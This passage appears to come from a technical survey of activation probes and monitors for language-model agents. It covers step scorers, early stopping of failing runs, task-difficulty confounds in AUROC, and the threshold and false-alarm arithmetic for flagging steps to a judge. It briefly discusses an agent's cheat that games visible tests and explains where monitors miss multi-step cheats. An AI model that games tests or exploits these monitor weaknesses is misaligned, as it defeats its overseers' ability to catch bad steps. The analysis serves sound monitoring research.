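promise: ½(M_t − Q̂_t)²

progress: [(M_t − M_{t−1}) − (Q̂_t − Q̂_{t−1})]²

and the model minimises their sum. Suppose the labels for two neighbouring steps are 0.60 and 0.25. A model that gives 0.80 and 0.45 is 0.2 too high both times. It has a promise loss of 0.02 per step but no progress loss, because it gets the drop right. Scores of 0.40 and 0.45 have errors of the same size, but they show a small rise instead of a drop, and the progress loss is 0.16.

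Xi and colleagues justify the progress term with the example of an agent that has to leave a page to log in before it can post a comment. They argue that a scorer trained only on promise may undervalue this detour. But a correct Q would already rise when the agent opens the login page, so the term probably helps by correcting errors in the estimates of Q.

The labels come from 16 complete runs per task, without restarts. Each label is the model's own score for the previous step plus the later changes in score, with distant changes counting less. The last step's label is the actual reward. The labels for early steps are poor at first, but information about the outcome spreads back to them as training continues.

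The researchers compared the resulting scorer with two others, one that scores only the outcome and one that gives each step the reward of its whole run. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-3B with beam search, in which the agent proposes eight actions from each of eight partial runs and the scorer keeps the best eight. BabyAI is a grid world with written instructions, and TextCraft is a crafting game. The BabyAI figures are average rewards and the others are success rates, all in percent.

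| Scorer | WebShop | BabyAI | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, agent fine-tuned on expert runs | 46.0 | 67.4 | 29.8 |
| Outcome only | 57.0 | 83.7 | 43.3 |
| Run's reward given to each step | 54.5 | 89.1 | 44.3 |
| AgentPRM | 76.0 | 89.8 | 56.7 |

Each test used about 100 tasks, so a gap of a few points could be due to chance, but the leads on WebShop and TextCraft are larger than that. When the agent instead generated many complete runs and the scorer picked one, Xi and colleagues report that AgentPRM was on average more than eight times as compute-efficient as the other scorers.

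They also compared their labels with Monte Carlo labels, which come from restarting the agent 16 times after each step. The Monte Carlo labels took 1.9 times as many tokens on WebShop and 2.8 times as many on BabyAI, and gave slightly worse results. But the comparison used a crude rule that labels a step 1 if any of the 16 continuations succeeds. A step with a true success rate of 10% would get that label 81% of the time, since 1 − 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 0.81. Labeling each step with the fraction of continuations that succeed might have worked better.

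### Checking answers during reasoning

Much of the evidence that a probe can do similar work comes from mathematics, where answers are easy to verify. Reasoning models often reach an answer, then recheck it and try again several times. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) split such reasoning into parts at words like "wait" and "alternatively". They used Gemini 2.0 Flash to extract the answer from each part and label it correct or incorrect by comparing it with the true answer. They then trained a probe to predict this label from the activation at the end of each part. In many cases a linear probe was enough.

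For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the probe's AUROC was 0.84 on the MATH dataset and 0.67 on logic puzzles. Its scores on MATH were also well calibrated, differing from the actual rate of correct answers by 0.03 on average. When the researchers applied the same probe to harder competition problems, AUROC fell only to 0.76, but the calibration gap rose to 0.28. A threshold chosen on one kind of problem may therefore fail on another, even if the scores still rank answers usefully.

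Zhang and colleagues then used the probe to end the reasoning once an answer scored above a threshold. On MATH, a threshold of 0.85 saved 24% of the tokens and lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 88.2%. A threshold of 0.9 saved 19% with no loss of accuracy. For a similar number of tokens, the probe gave 87.4% accuracy, compared with about 82.5% from stopping after a fixed number of answers. They applied the rule to reasoning the model had already finished, so a live system would also need to recognise when an answer has appeared.

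This probe predicts whether the latest answer is right, which is different from predicting value (V). A model that has just written a wrong answer may still correct it, so V can be high when the probe's score is low.

### A probe trained on its own next score

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, train a probe on value itself. It is a small two-layer neural network that reads one activation at a time. If V_t is its score after t tokens and T is the number of tokens in the response, its temporal-difference loss is, leaving out a discount factor,

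(V_1 − V_0)² + (V_2 − V_1)² + ... + (V_T − V_{T−1})² + (r − V_T)².

The temporal-difference loss trains each score to match the next one, and the last score to match the final reward. Regression would instead compare every score directly with that reward. The researchers prefer the temporal-difference loss because it makes neighbouring scores consistent, while a probe trained by regression can rely on fixed features of the question.

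A small example shows how the choice of loss affects which probe scores best. Suppose a model answers a question correctly half the time. After one step, it is equally likely to be in a good position, with a 90% chance of success, or a bad one, with a 10% chance. The table gives the expected losses for three possible probes.

| Score before the step, then after it | Temporal-difference loss | Regression loss |
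|---|---|---|
| 0.5, then 0.9 or 0.1 (the true values) | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 0.5, then 0.5 either way | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.5, then 0.7 or 0.3 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The regression loss is lowest at the true values. The temporal-difference loss, taken literally, is no lower at the true values than at a constant score, and is lowest at a compromise between the two. The usual remedy is to treat the later score as a fixed target, so that training changes only the earlier score. The last scores then settle at 0.9 and 0.1, and the first at their average, 0.5. A developer who uses this loss should check that the code keeps the later score fixed.

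With unlimited data, regression and temporal-difference training would both find the true values, but temporal-difference training has an advantage when data is limited. Under regression, every position in a response has the same noisy label, so the probe can reduce its loss quickly by recognising the question. Temporal-difference training uses a fixed target from the next position, which is less noisy because it already reflects many responses. The probe can still score the question instead of the progress, since a score that never changes during a response has no error until the end.

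The study's main tests cannot settle this, because they read the score before the model writes anything, when only the question is available. Across four models and two datasets, the average AUROC was 0.67, compared with 0.62 for the question's length alone. When the score was read at the end of the response, AUROC was mostly above 0.8. Fewer than 1% of the numbers in an activation were enough for the prediction.

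The researchers trained a second probe to predict step credit directly. They estimated V at each paragraph break by restarting the model several times, and used the change in V between breaks as the label, keeping only changes larger than 0.3. The probe then guided a search in which the model wrote four candidate continuations and kept the one with the highest score. Mean accuracy on 500 MATH problems was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% for choosing at random and 67.3% for asking the model how likely each candidate was to be correct. This is the clearest sign that a probe can supply useful step credit, but the model was only solving math problems in text, without tools or an environment.

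### Looking ahead in coding agents

Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026), in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, study an agent much like the one that fixes `parse_date`. They collected 22,714 runs (median 52 steps) by two open models on real software tasks. They ran the tests on the program after each edit and trained linear probes to predict the results from the agent's activations.

For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the stronger model, a probe predicted whether the current program passed all its tests with an AUROC of up to 0.83. For Laguna-XS.2, the figure was 0.73 on the same benchmark. The probes also worked on a second benchmark without retraining, though their AUROC fell by 0.04 to 0.09.

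The researchers then trained probes to predict the test results of the agent's program a given number of steps later. For Laguna-XS.2 on its long runs, AUROC fell from 0.77 for the current program to about 0.55 at 25 steps ahead on one benchmark, and from 0.82 to about 0.65 on the other. Silva and colleagues interpret these results as evidence that the agent anticipates its future edits. However, half of all runs had two edits or fewer, and each version keeps its label until the next edit. The program 25 steps later may often be the current one, so a probe could do better than chance without any information about future edits.

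These probes could help a monitor judge, before the agent runs the tests, whether an edit has worked. They don't directly estimate the run's chance of success, because the agent can still repair a broken program or break a correct one before it submits.

### Stopping doomed runs

The most complete use of a value-like probe on agents is a system that stops runs likely to fail. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested it on TextCraft and WebShop with three small models (Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Qwen3-1.7B), using 800 runs for each pairing of model and environment. For each of the first six rounds, they used a separate linear probe to predict whether the run would fail from the activations at the last token of the agent's action.

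On TextCraft, activations from the first round already predicted success, with an AUROC of 0.86 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.81 for Qwen3-1.7B. On WebShop, the AUROC for Qwen3-1.7B rose from 0.591 in round one to 0.896 by round three, and for Llama it was near chance in the first two rounds.

The main risk is stopping a run that would have succeeded. Ruan and colleagues use "recall" for the share of successful runs that the system lets finish. A successful run has to pass every check, so small losses can add up. If two checks each pass 98% of successful runs, the overall recall is 98% if they stop the same runs but only 96% if they stop different ones. The system therefore has to decide how much of the permitted loss to spend in each round:

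1. Score every run with probes that never saw its task in training, and divide the tasks into a calibration set (20%), a validation set (20%) and a test set (60%).
2. List the possible budgets. Each round must pass at least 85%, 90%, 95%, 98%, 99% or 100% of the successful runs that reach it, where 100% switches the check off. Six options in six rounds make 46,656 combinations.
3. For each combination, set each round's threshold on the calibration set. The threshold is as strict as possible while a 95% confidence bound on the pass rate for successful runs still meets the round's budget.
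4. Apply all six checks together to the validation runs, and record the overall recall and the tokens saved.
5. Discard every combination whose recall is less than two percentage points above the target. Of the rest, choose the one that saves the most tokens. If none is left, stop no runs.

The confidence bound in the third step makes the system more conservative when there are few successful calibration runs. Suppose 60 such runs reach a round with a 90% budget. If the check stops one of them, the lower bound on its pass rate is 92.3%, which is acceptable. If it stops two, the bound is 89.9%, which is too low. With a 98% budget, the check cannot operate, because even passing all 60 runs gives a bound of only 95.1%.

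A developer who needs a formal guarantee of recall can test the chosen system once on new runs. However good the probe is, the test requires at least 149 successful runs for a 98% recall target and 299 for 99%.

The table shows the percentage of generated tokens saved. The single check is the best system that can stop runs in only one round.

| Environment and agent | Single check, 90% recall | Six rounds, 90% recall | Six rounds, 95% recall |
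|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft, Qwen-2.5-7B | 40.1 | 60.2 | 45.0 |
| TextCraft, Llama-3.2-3B | 22.0 | 34.7 | 17.2 |
| TextCraft, Qwen3-1.7B | 29.9 | 47.3 | 26.8 |
| WebShop, Qwen-2.5-7B | 19.2 | 35.9 | 20.6 |
| WebShop, Llama-3.2-3B | 2.8 | 24.7 | 13.6 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B | 8.3 | 54.9 | 41.5 |

Spreading the budget helped most on WebShop with Llama and Qwen3-1.7B, where the signal appeared late. Giving every round the same budget saved at most 8.3%, and nothing on WebShop. Average recall on the test set stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the target in every case.

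A recall of 90% still means losing one success in ten. In the best case, the agent uses 39.8% of the original tokens to get 90% of the successes, so it uses 0.398 / 0.9 = 44% as many tokens per success. In the weakest case, it uses 84% as many. Savings also depend on how often the agent fails, because a reliable agent spends few tokens on runs that fail. The results for these small models therefore can't be carried over to stronger agents.

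The scores in the table combine the probe with simple behavioural features, such as token counts and error messages, but the probe alone saved about as much. At 95% recall on WebShop with Qwen3-1.7B, the probe alone saved 41.6% of tokens, while the behavioural features alone saved 9.9%. Ruan and colleagues did not compare the probe with a language-model judge or a trained step scorer like AgentPRM. They replayed recorded runs and did not measure savings in time or money. The probe may partly be detecting task difficulty, but that would matter less for saving tokens than for assigning credit to steps.

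### From value to approval

A monitor that stops low-value runs would not stop the cheat in `parse_date`. If the visible tests decide the reward and the value was 0.3 after the failed test, the cheat gets a credit of about +0.7, probably the highest in the run, even though an overseer should disapprove of it.

Temporal-difference training widens this gap when a cheat takes many steps. The training target at each position is based on the predicted value at the next, so the high value of a successful cheat also raises the scores of the steps that prepare for it.

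Approval-based training such as MONA would therefore need a different probe that reproduces the overseer's forward-looking score for each step. None of the studies described so far trains such a probe, so they don't test how well one could replace the overseer's approval. Their probes learn from harm labels, correct answers, test results or final outcomes, and Heath's learned approval was for a grid world, not a language-model agent.

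Labels for such a probe might take less work to collect than good value labels, because the overseer scores each step once and nobody has to restart the agent. The harder requirement is that the agent's activations encode how the overseer would judge the step, including when the agent expects the step to earn reward.

The nearest comparison uses a judge's activations instead of the agent's. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) asked language models to rate single responses and found the written ratings unstable and often tied. When rating the same response repeatedly, even the most consistent model gave its most common rating less than 80% of the time. The researchers then trained linear probes on the judge's activation just before it wrote its rating. They call these probes, along with two methods based on the judge's output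 probabilities, "latent judges".

A probe on the activations of the judge model Phi-4, trained on pairs of better and worse responses, picked the preferred response 80% of the time on average, compared with 74% for Phi-4's written ratings from 1 to 10. Averaging the possible ratings, weighted by the probability Phi-4 assigned to each, also reached 80% without any training. A linear probe can therefore extract a finer judgement of quality than the judge's written score. But the judge still has to read the whole response, so the probe only saves it from writing a verdict. The ratings also apply to finished responses, not to a step's effect on what comes later.

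The probe was worse at matching scores on a scale, with an average correlation with reference ratings of 0.46, compared with 0.59 for Phi-4's written ratings. Girrbach and colleagues suggest that training the probe to choose between good and bad pushed its scores towards the extremes. This would matter in MONA, which adds approval to the immediate reward, so the size of each score counts as well as the order. A probe for that purpose should learn from the overseer's numerical scores, not only from which of two steps the overseer prefers.

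## Checking that the probe judges the run and not the task

A probe can predict success with a high AUROC without detecting anything about how the current run is going. Some tasks are harder than others, and an agent's activations carry a lot of information about the task. A probe that uses only this information gives every attempt at a task about the same score, so it can't help a monitor decide whether a given attempt has gone wrong. Splitting the data by task doesn't remove the problem.

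### Two Django tasks

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, by EsfandyariDoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, illustrates the problem with two tasks from Django, a web framework written in Python. One agent attempted each task ten times, solving django-10914 nine times and django-10973 once. A predictor could ignore what happened in each run and give every attempt its task's failure rate, 0.1 for the easy task and 0.9 for the hard one.

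Ten failed and ten successful runs make 100 pairs, each with one failed and one successful run. A pair counts for one point if the failed run has the higher failure score, and half a point if the scores are tied.

| Failed run | Successful run | Pairs | Failed run's score is | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task | Easy task | 9 × 9 = 81 | higher | 81 |
| Easy task | Hard task | 1 × 1 = 1 | lower | 0 |
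| Easy task | Easy task | 1 × 9 = 9 | equal | 4.5 |
| Hard task | Hard task | 9 × 1 = 9 | equal | 4.5 |

The total is 90 points out of 100, so the pooled AUROC is 0.900. Within-task AUROC uses only the 18 pairs in the last two rows. All 18 are ties, so the within-task AUROC is 0.500, the same as guessing.

Within-task AUROC uses only mixed tasks, which have at least one success and one failure. The two runs in a pair must also come from the same agent, because otherwise a predictor could score well just by recognising the stronger agent.

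### How little the same-task pairs count

Pooled AUROC is a weighted average of the two kinds of comparison:

A_pool = w·A_within + (1 − w)·A_cross

Here w is the share of pairs that come from the same task. If task u has P_u failed and N_u successful runs, then

w = Σ P_u·N_u / (Σ P_u × Σ N_u).

In the Django example, w is 18/100 = 0.18 and A_cross is 81/82, or about 0.988. The formula gives 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 0.988 = 0.90, as before.

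With only two tasks, w is unusually large, because each additional task adds far more cross-task pairs than same-task pairs. When the coding agent Laguna-XS.2 attempted each of 500 tasks ten times, w was 0.00068. In the study's three larger collections of runs, it was between 0.000034 and 0.00025. In all four collections, therefore, more than 99.9% of the pairs compared different tasks or different agents.

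At w = 0.00068, improving the ranking within every task from random to perfect, without changing the cross-task comparisons, would raise pooled AUROC by only 0.5 × 0.00068 = 0.00034. A probe that detected failing runs would also rank cross-task pairs better, so its pooled AUROC would rise by more than that. But a probe that detected only hard tasks could reach the same pooled AUROC.

Task difficulty alone can produce a very high AUROC. On 80,036 runs by three Llama-3 models, EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues scored each run by the failure rate of the same model's other attempts at the task and got a pooled AUROC of 0.945. A developer doesn't have these failure rates for a new task, and a predictor that used only the issue text and repository name reached about 0.60. On a more varied benchmark, however, a predictor that used only the difficulty tier and subject area assigned by the benchmark's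 creators reached 0.826.

### Probes on two coding agents

To test whether activations contain more than this, the researchers used the runs that Silva and colleagues had collected from Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues. They cut each run after turns 1, 3, 5 and 10 and replayed the recorded tokens through the model. They then trained linear probes to predict, from the activations at the last token the agent had produced, whether the run would fail.

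The mean within-task AUROC was 0.509 for Qwen and 0.513 for Laguna. After correction for the number of tests, Qwen had only one combination of layer and turn with an AUROC significantly above chance (0.551), and Laguna had none.

For comparison, the researchers trained a predictor on three measures of length: the number of tokens so far, its logarithm and the number of turns. On Laguna's runs, the length predictor's pooled AUROC was higher than the best probe's by 0.071, 0.093, 0.055 and 0.029 at the four checkpoints, but its within-task AUROC was only 0.502 to 0.503. After one turn, much of the token count is the length of the task description, so the length predictor was probably measuring the task as well.

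Several checks make a simple software error unlikely. When the researchers gave the probe a feature that encoded the outcome, it reached an AUROC of 1.000. With random noise or shuffled labels, it stayed near 0.5. They also calculated the smallest effect the Laguna experiment could reliably detect. The standard error was 0.0193, and a test at the usual 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting an effect 2.80 standard errors away from guessing:

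0.5 + 2.80 × 0.0193 = 0.554.

A true within-task AUROC of 0.53 could therefore easily have gone unnoticed, but one of 0.60 or more probably would not have.

There are two reasons for caution. First, the researchers excluded Laguna runs longer than 16,000 tokens to save memory, which left 142 of the 203 mixed tasks. The median run in the whole collection has about 36,000 tokens, so the Laguna result probably comes from unusually short runs. Second, the activations encoded run length almost perfectly, yet the probe predicted outcomes less well than three length features did. It evidently didn't use all the information available to it, and may also have missed a weak sign of failure. The check with the outcome-encoding feature doesn't rule this out, because that feature gave the strongest possible signal.

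### Later turns and weaker agents

The same study found clearer signs of failure later in runs. Its predictors used behaviour such as message lengths, errors, repetition and the variety of tools. On runs by the Llama-3 models, within-task AUROC rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. Both figures cover the same 63,657 runs, so the rise isn't due to short runs dropping out. Training the predictor directly to rank attempts at the same task helped only a little, giving 0.547 after five turns.

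Within-task AUROC also tends to be lower for stronger agents. On 67,074 runs by the much stronger Qwen3-Coder-480B, it stayed between 0.49 and 0.51 from turn 2 to turn 20. Across 17 models on another benchmark, its correlation with capability was −0.66. It was 0.832 for the weakest model and 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. These individual figures are rough, because the benchmark has only about 1,000 same-task pairs, or around 60 per model. The Llama models show the same trend, however, with 0.636 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.569 for the 405-billion-parameter one after ten turns. Perhaps weak agents fail in obvious ways, such as repeating a broken command, while a strong agent's failed attempt looks like competent work until the final tests.

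Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Continue or Restart?*, looked for early signs of failure in the text of 147,002 coding-agent runs. One of their monitors, a fine-tuned language model with 0.6 billion parameters, had a within-task AUROC of 0.50 after 20,000 tokens (95% interval 0.48 to 0.51). By that point, 88% of the active runs in the largest collection had run tests and 33% had edited code, so there was some work to judge. This study doesn't test activations, and it isn't fully independent of the other one, because they share an author, Wesley Assunção, and both use the Qwen3-Coder runs.

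### The same problem in reasoning

Probes on mathematical reasoning have the same weakness. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) reconstructs an experiment in which Joey David predicted from the first four tokens of a model's reasoning whether its answer would be correct. The reconstruction used public data with 256 solutions to each of 128 problems, all by a 7-billion-parameter model. The probe's AUROC was 0.849 when solutions to all the problems were pooled, close to David's 0.84. Among solutions to the same problem, its AUROC was 0.496, about chance, measured on the 22 problems with enough successes and failures.

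The pooled figure also fell to 0.586 by token 16. Bulut concludes that the first activations still carry information about the problem, and that this information fades as the model writes. He obtained the activations by replaying the solutions through a compressed copy of the model, so they differ somewhat from the originals.

A probe trained mainly on differences between problems could miss a signal that separates failed from successful attempts at the same problem. Bulut therefore subtracted each problem's average activation and trained a new probe on what remained. Its within-problem AUROC was at chance at token 4, rose to 0.556 at token 32 and stayed between 0.52 and 0.54 after that. Separate probes for each problem found a strong signal from the start in three problems, which accounted for only 84 of the 2,178 failures. In two of them, the failed solutions were four to six times shorter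 than the successful ones, because the model had answered without reasoning. The activations therefore revealed failing attempts mainly on problems the model rarely failed.

In a separate analysis of 192,315 solutions by DeepSeek-R1, Bulut predicted each outcome from the results of other attempts at the same problem. The pooled AUROC was 0.873, even though 92% of the problems had only one other attempt. Published AUROCs for probes on reasoning range from 0.79 to 0.95. Bulut predicts that probes that check intermediate answers, like the one Zhang and colleagues trained, would also score considerably lower on a within-problem test. Nobody has tested this prediction, and those probes do have a finished answer to assess.

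Measures of a model's certainty have the same problem. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) reports a pooled AUROC of 0.799 for one such measure, the logit gap, but only 0.583 for pairs of answers to the same question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found a stronger signal in the activations of models that run the same layers repeatedly, with a probe AUROC of 0.740 on 73 pairs of correct and incorrect answers to the same question. But a simple classifier using word frequencies in the same 48 tokens did equally well, so a monitor for these answers wouldn't need activations.

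### How accurate early stopping has to be

EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues tested when early stopping helps by replaying recorded runs under a fixed token budget and counting how many tasks the agent solved. A scheduler used another model's success rates to choose which task to attempt next. The researchers then added artificial monitors that stopped unpromising runs after five turns, and varied the monitors' within-task AUROC.

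On 250 of Laguna's tasks, stopping runs increased the number solved only when the monitor's AUROC was at least about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, or about 0.93 with 5 million. When the monitor made more of its mistakes on hard tasks, it needed a higher AUROC, between 0.90 and 1.00. For Qwen3-Coder-480B, even a perfect monitor didn't help with 2 to 10 million tokens, but it did with 25 million. The real early monitors in the study reached an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.55.

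Choosing the right tasks helped far more. With 2 million tokens, Qwen3.6 solved 162 of its tasks when the scheduler chose the order and 53 when it took them in turn. The scheduler also used each task's average token use, calculated from the recorded runs, which a developer wouldn't have for new tasks.

The threshold of 0.84 to 0.93 applies to a developer who can drop hard tasks and use the tokens elsewhere. If the agent must attempt every task users submit, the developer can instead stop a run and restart the same task. Srinivasan and colleagues compared two restart policies with letting the run continue, under a shared token limit. Continuing solved more tasks at a lower average cost than either policy in 216 of 224 configurations. A restart discards everything the agent has learned about the repository and leaves fewer tokens for the new attempt.

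Their restarts worked better when a monitor chose which runs to stop than when the choice was random. With a limit of 75,000 tokens, the advantage was up to 1.98 percentage points. Almost all of it came from stopping fewer runs on easy tasks. The monitor's choice between attempts at the same task changed the success rate by only −0.11 to +0.24 points.

A developer who only wants to save tokens, and accepts losing some runs that would have succeeded, doesn't need to meet the 0.84 threshold. But if the probe detects only task difficulty, screening the tasks before the agent starts would save more tokens.

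### Why other early-stopping results look better

Ruan and colleagues saved many tokens by using probes to stop runs, but their agents were small models working in a crafting game and a simulated shop, not in large code repositories. Failures of weaker agents seem easier to detect, so these probes may have found real differences between attempts at the same task. However, the study reports tokens saved and AUROC pooled over tasks, not the number of tasks solved within a budget, so task difficulty could account for part of the result.

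The round at which a probe starts to do well gives some evidence of whether it is judging the run or the task. In the crafting game, the probes for two of the three agents did well from the first round, which task difficulty could easily explain. In the shop, the probe for Qwen3-1.7B improved sharply by the third round. The task had not changed, so the probe may have been responding to the agent's progress. But the improvement could also have come from search results that revealed how hard the task was, or from the runs that finished early dropping out.

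The existing data could help show whether the probe judges the run or the task. Ruan and colleagues ran each agent eight times on each of 100 crafting tasks and four times on each of 200 shopping tasks, so within-task AUROC is easy to compute. If 40 of the crafting tasks had evenly mixed outcomes, a true value of about 0.60 would probably be detectable. A second test would replace each run's probe score with the average score of the other attempts at the same task, then repeat the stopping experiment. If the savings stayed the same, the probe would be estimating task difficulty. To separate the effect of agent strength from that of the environment, researchers would need to repeat the within-task test with small and large agents in both kinds of environment.

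A text monitor has also produced good results on software tasks. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model partly on pairs of successful and failed runs of the same task at similar stages, and also to estimate how many of the target tests the current code would pass. The monitor raised no alarms in the first 20 steps. With a threshold meant to stop about 5% of runs that would have succeeded, it reduced token use by 14.6% to 20.4% across four agents. The largest reduction was for Qwen3.6-27B, where a rule based only on the number of steps reduced token use by 11.4%.

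These results fit the finding that signs of failure appear later in a run. Srinivasan and colleagues adapted the same monitor but trained it only on final outcomes and tested it after 20,000 tokens, when it could not distinguish between attempts at the same task. Success also depends on what happens after an alarm. With a looser threshold, Wang and colleagues raised Qwen3.6-27B's success rate from 66.6% to 71.8% by giving the new attempt optional access to the stopped run's edits. Restarting without the edits gave 66.8%.

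### Why the confound matters in training

A probe's score is useless as a reward if it reflects only the task. This is an inference from how training works, since none of these studies trained an agent on such a score.

Many reinforcement learning methods run the agent several times on the same task and reward each attempt by how far its score exceeds the group's average. Suppose the probe gives attempt i the score s_i = d + e_i, where d depends on the task and e_i on the attempt. Subtracting the average gives

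s_i − s̄ = (d + e_i) − (d + ē) = e_i − ē.

The task's contribution d cancels out. If the score is the same for every attempt, each attempt gets a reward of zero and no step gets any credit. If credit is instead the change in score from one step to the next, a constant score also gives every step zero credit. A probe with a pooled AUROC of 0.9 could therefore give the agent nothing to learn from.

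e_i will usually contain some noise. Suppose four attempts get scores of 0.300, 0.302, 0.298 and 0.300, differing only because of noise. Some training methods divide each score's difference from the average by the group's standard deviation, which is about 0.0014 here. The rewards become 0, 1.41, −1.41 and 0, as large as they could be if the attempts differed in an important way, so the agent would learn from noise.

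### A test protocol

The protocol below is for a probe that predicts success. For a probe that detects cheating, it would use cheating and honest attempts at the same task instead of failed and successful runs.

1. Run the same agent on each task several times, with the same settings. For M mixed tasks with five successes and five failures each, the standard error of within-task AUROC is roughly 0.19/√M. About 100 such tasks are enough to detect a true value of 0.554, but detecting 0.53 takes about 320. Only 35% to 41% of tasks were mixed for the two agents in the probe experiment, so 320 mixed tasks would require about 800 to 900 tasks and ten times as many runs. Uneven outcomes would increase the number further.

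2. Split the data by task, as in training, so that no test task influences the probe's weights or settings.

3. Score runs after fixed numbers of turns or tokens, not after a fraction of the finished run. A live monitor doesn't know how long the run will be, and the final length can reveal the outcome. In one of the monitors that EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues tested, scoring after 25% of the run gave an AUROC of 0.630, compared with 0.566 after a similar but fixed number of turns. When comparing checkpoints, use only runs that reach the last one.

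4. Build a baseline that has no information about the current run. One version predicts the outcome from the task description, and another uses the task's failure rate. For pooled AUROC, calculate that rate without the run being scored. For within-task AUROC, give all attempts the same rate, or the baseline will fall below chance. In the Django example, the one failed attempt at the easy task has nine successful companions, while each successful attempt has only eight, so leaving out the current run ranks the failure as the safest attempt.

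5. Build a second baseline from the number of tokens and turns so far. A probe that can't beat it within tasks has not shown that it detects more than length.

6. Retrain the probe with outcomes shuffled among the attempts at each task. Each task keeps its failure rate, so the difference in pooled AUROC shows how much the real labels add. Silva and colleagues shuffled labels without this restriction, which also removes the link between task and outcome. Their AUROC of 0.83 for detecting correct code may therefore still owe something to task difficulty, although their labels could change during a run.

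7. Report within-task AUROC with a confidence interval that treats each task as one unit, along with pooled AUROC and w. If the probe will stop runs, also compare it with letting every run continue and with choosing tasks by difficulty, using the same token budget for all three.

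## Setting thresholds and sending doubtful steps to a judge

Even a probe that correctly ranks attempts at the same task only produces scores. A monitor must use each score to decide whether to let the step pass, ask a judge about it, or stop the agent. AUROC is a poor predictor of how well these decisions will work, because it doesn't depend on how many steps a run has or how rare bad steps are.

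### False alarms over a whole run

Take a probe with an FPR of 1% per step and harmless runs of 50 steps. If its errors are independent from step to step, the chance that a run raises at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.395,

so about 39% of harmless runs set off the monitor. To bring this down to 5% of runs, the developer would need an FPR of about 0.1% per step, and at that threshold the probe would catch fewer bad steps.

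Errors within a run are usually correlated, so false alarms are concentrated in fewer runs, though the average is still half a false alarm per run. In the extreme case, where all 50 steps of a run get the same verdict, 1% of harmless runs raise 50 alarms each and the rest raise none.

Real agents fall in between. Suppose 5% of harmless runs involve security code whose vocabulary triggers the probe, giving those runs an FPR of 15% per step. An FPR of 0.26% on all other runs keeps the average at 1%. Nearly every security run then raises an alarm, along with 12% of the others. In total, 17% of harmless runs raise an alarm, which is much better than 39%, but the false alarms disproportionately affect people who work on security code.

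Correlation also affects misses. Suppose a cheat takes five steps and the probe has a 60% chance of catching each one. It then has a 99% chance of catching at least one step if its errors are independent, but only a 60% chance if whatever makes it miss one step makes it miss them all.

### A million steps with a thousand bad ones

Suppose an agent takes one million steps, of which 0.1% are bad. A probe with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5% flags 900 of the 1,000 bad steps and 49,950 of the 999,000 harmless ones, so only about one in 56 flagged steps is bad. The probe is therefore useless as an alarm that halts the agent. But if only the flagged steps are sent to a judge, the probe removes about 95% of the judge's calls and misses 100 bad steps.

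The probe in this example is good. Its TPR of 90% at an FPR of 5% corresponds to an AUROC of 0.98 if the scores of bad and harmless steps follow bell curves of equal width. Under the same assumption, other thresholds give the following results.

| FPR | TPR | Steps flagged | Bad steps missed | Share of flagged steps that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 43% | 1,434 | 565 | 30% |
| 1% | 73% | 10,716 | 274 | 6.8% |
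| 5% | 90% | 50,850 | 100 | 1.8% |
| 20% | 98% | 200,781 | 19 | 0.5% |

McKenzie and colleagues consider an FPR of 20% to 40% acceptable for a first stage, because a false alarm only triggers another classification. That is reasonable for a filter, but on this traffic it means 200,000 to 400,000 judge calls, only 60% to 80% fewer than judging every step.

The probe also reduces the number of false alarms that reach people. If the judge catches 90% of bad steps and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, judging all million steps would catch 900 bad steps and raise 9,990 false alarms. Judging only the steps the probe flagged would catch 810 bad steps and raise about 500 false alarms. This assumes that the judge's errors are independent of the probe's. If both wrongly flag the same harmless steps, all 9,990 false alarms could remain.

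Cutting the judge's calls by 95% can cut its cost by less than 95%. If the judge's first call in a run comes at step 40, none of the earlier steps are in its cache, and it has to process them all at full price. In the 50-step run from the cost estimates, with the same discount for cached tokens and 5% of steps flagged at random, the judge reads the equivalent of about 35,600 full-price tokens per run, compared with 172,500 for judging every step, a saving of 79%. Correlated flags increase the saving. If the same number of flags falls on half the steps of one run in ten, the judge never has to read the other nine runs, and the saving rises to 94%.

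### Setting the threshold on held-out runs

If an alarm will halt the agent, the developer should control the share of harmless runs that it halts. One simple method is to record the highest step score in each of a set of harmless runs, using tasks the probe has never trained on, and choose the threshold that only 5% of these maxima exceed. This method doesn't assume that errors at different steps are independent, because each maximum already reflects how the errors cluster. The runs have to be as long as those in use, since longer runs have higher maxima. With 200 runs, ten will exceed the threshold, but the true rate on new runs could still be anywhere from about 3% to 9%.

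If an alarm only triggers a judge, the developer can start from the judge's budget. To send the judge 5% of steps, the developer sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of step scores in recent traffic, which requires no labels. Estimating how many bad steps this threshold misses does require labelled bad steps, which are usually scarce. If the probe catches 27 of 30 held-out bad steps, its TPR is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from 73% to 98%. In the million-step example, that interval corresponds to between about 20 and 270 missed bad steps.

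A threshold of 0.5 has no special meaning. Developers often train a probe on equal numbers of bad and harmless steps, so its scores are at best correct when half of all steps are bad. A score of 0.9 then corresponds to odds of 9 to 1 that a step is bad. If only one step in 1,000 is bad, those odds must be multiplied by 1/999, which gives a probability of about 0.9%.

### Averaging the probe's score with the judge's

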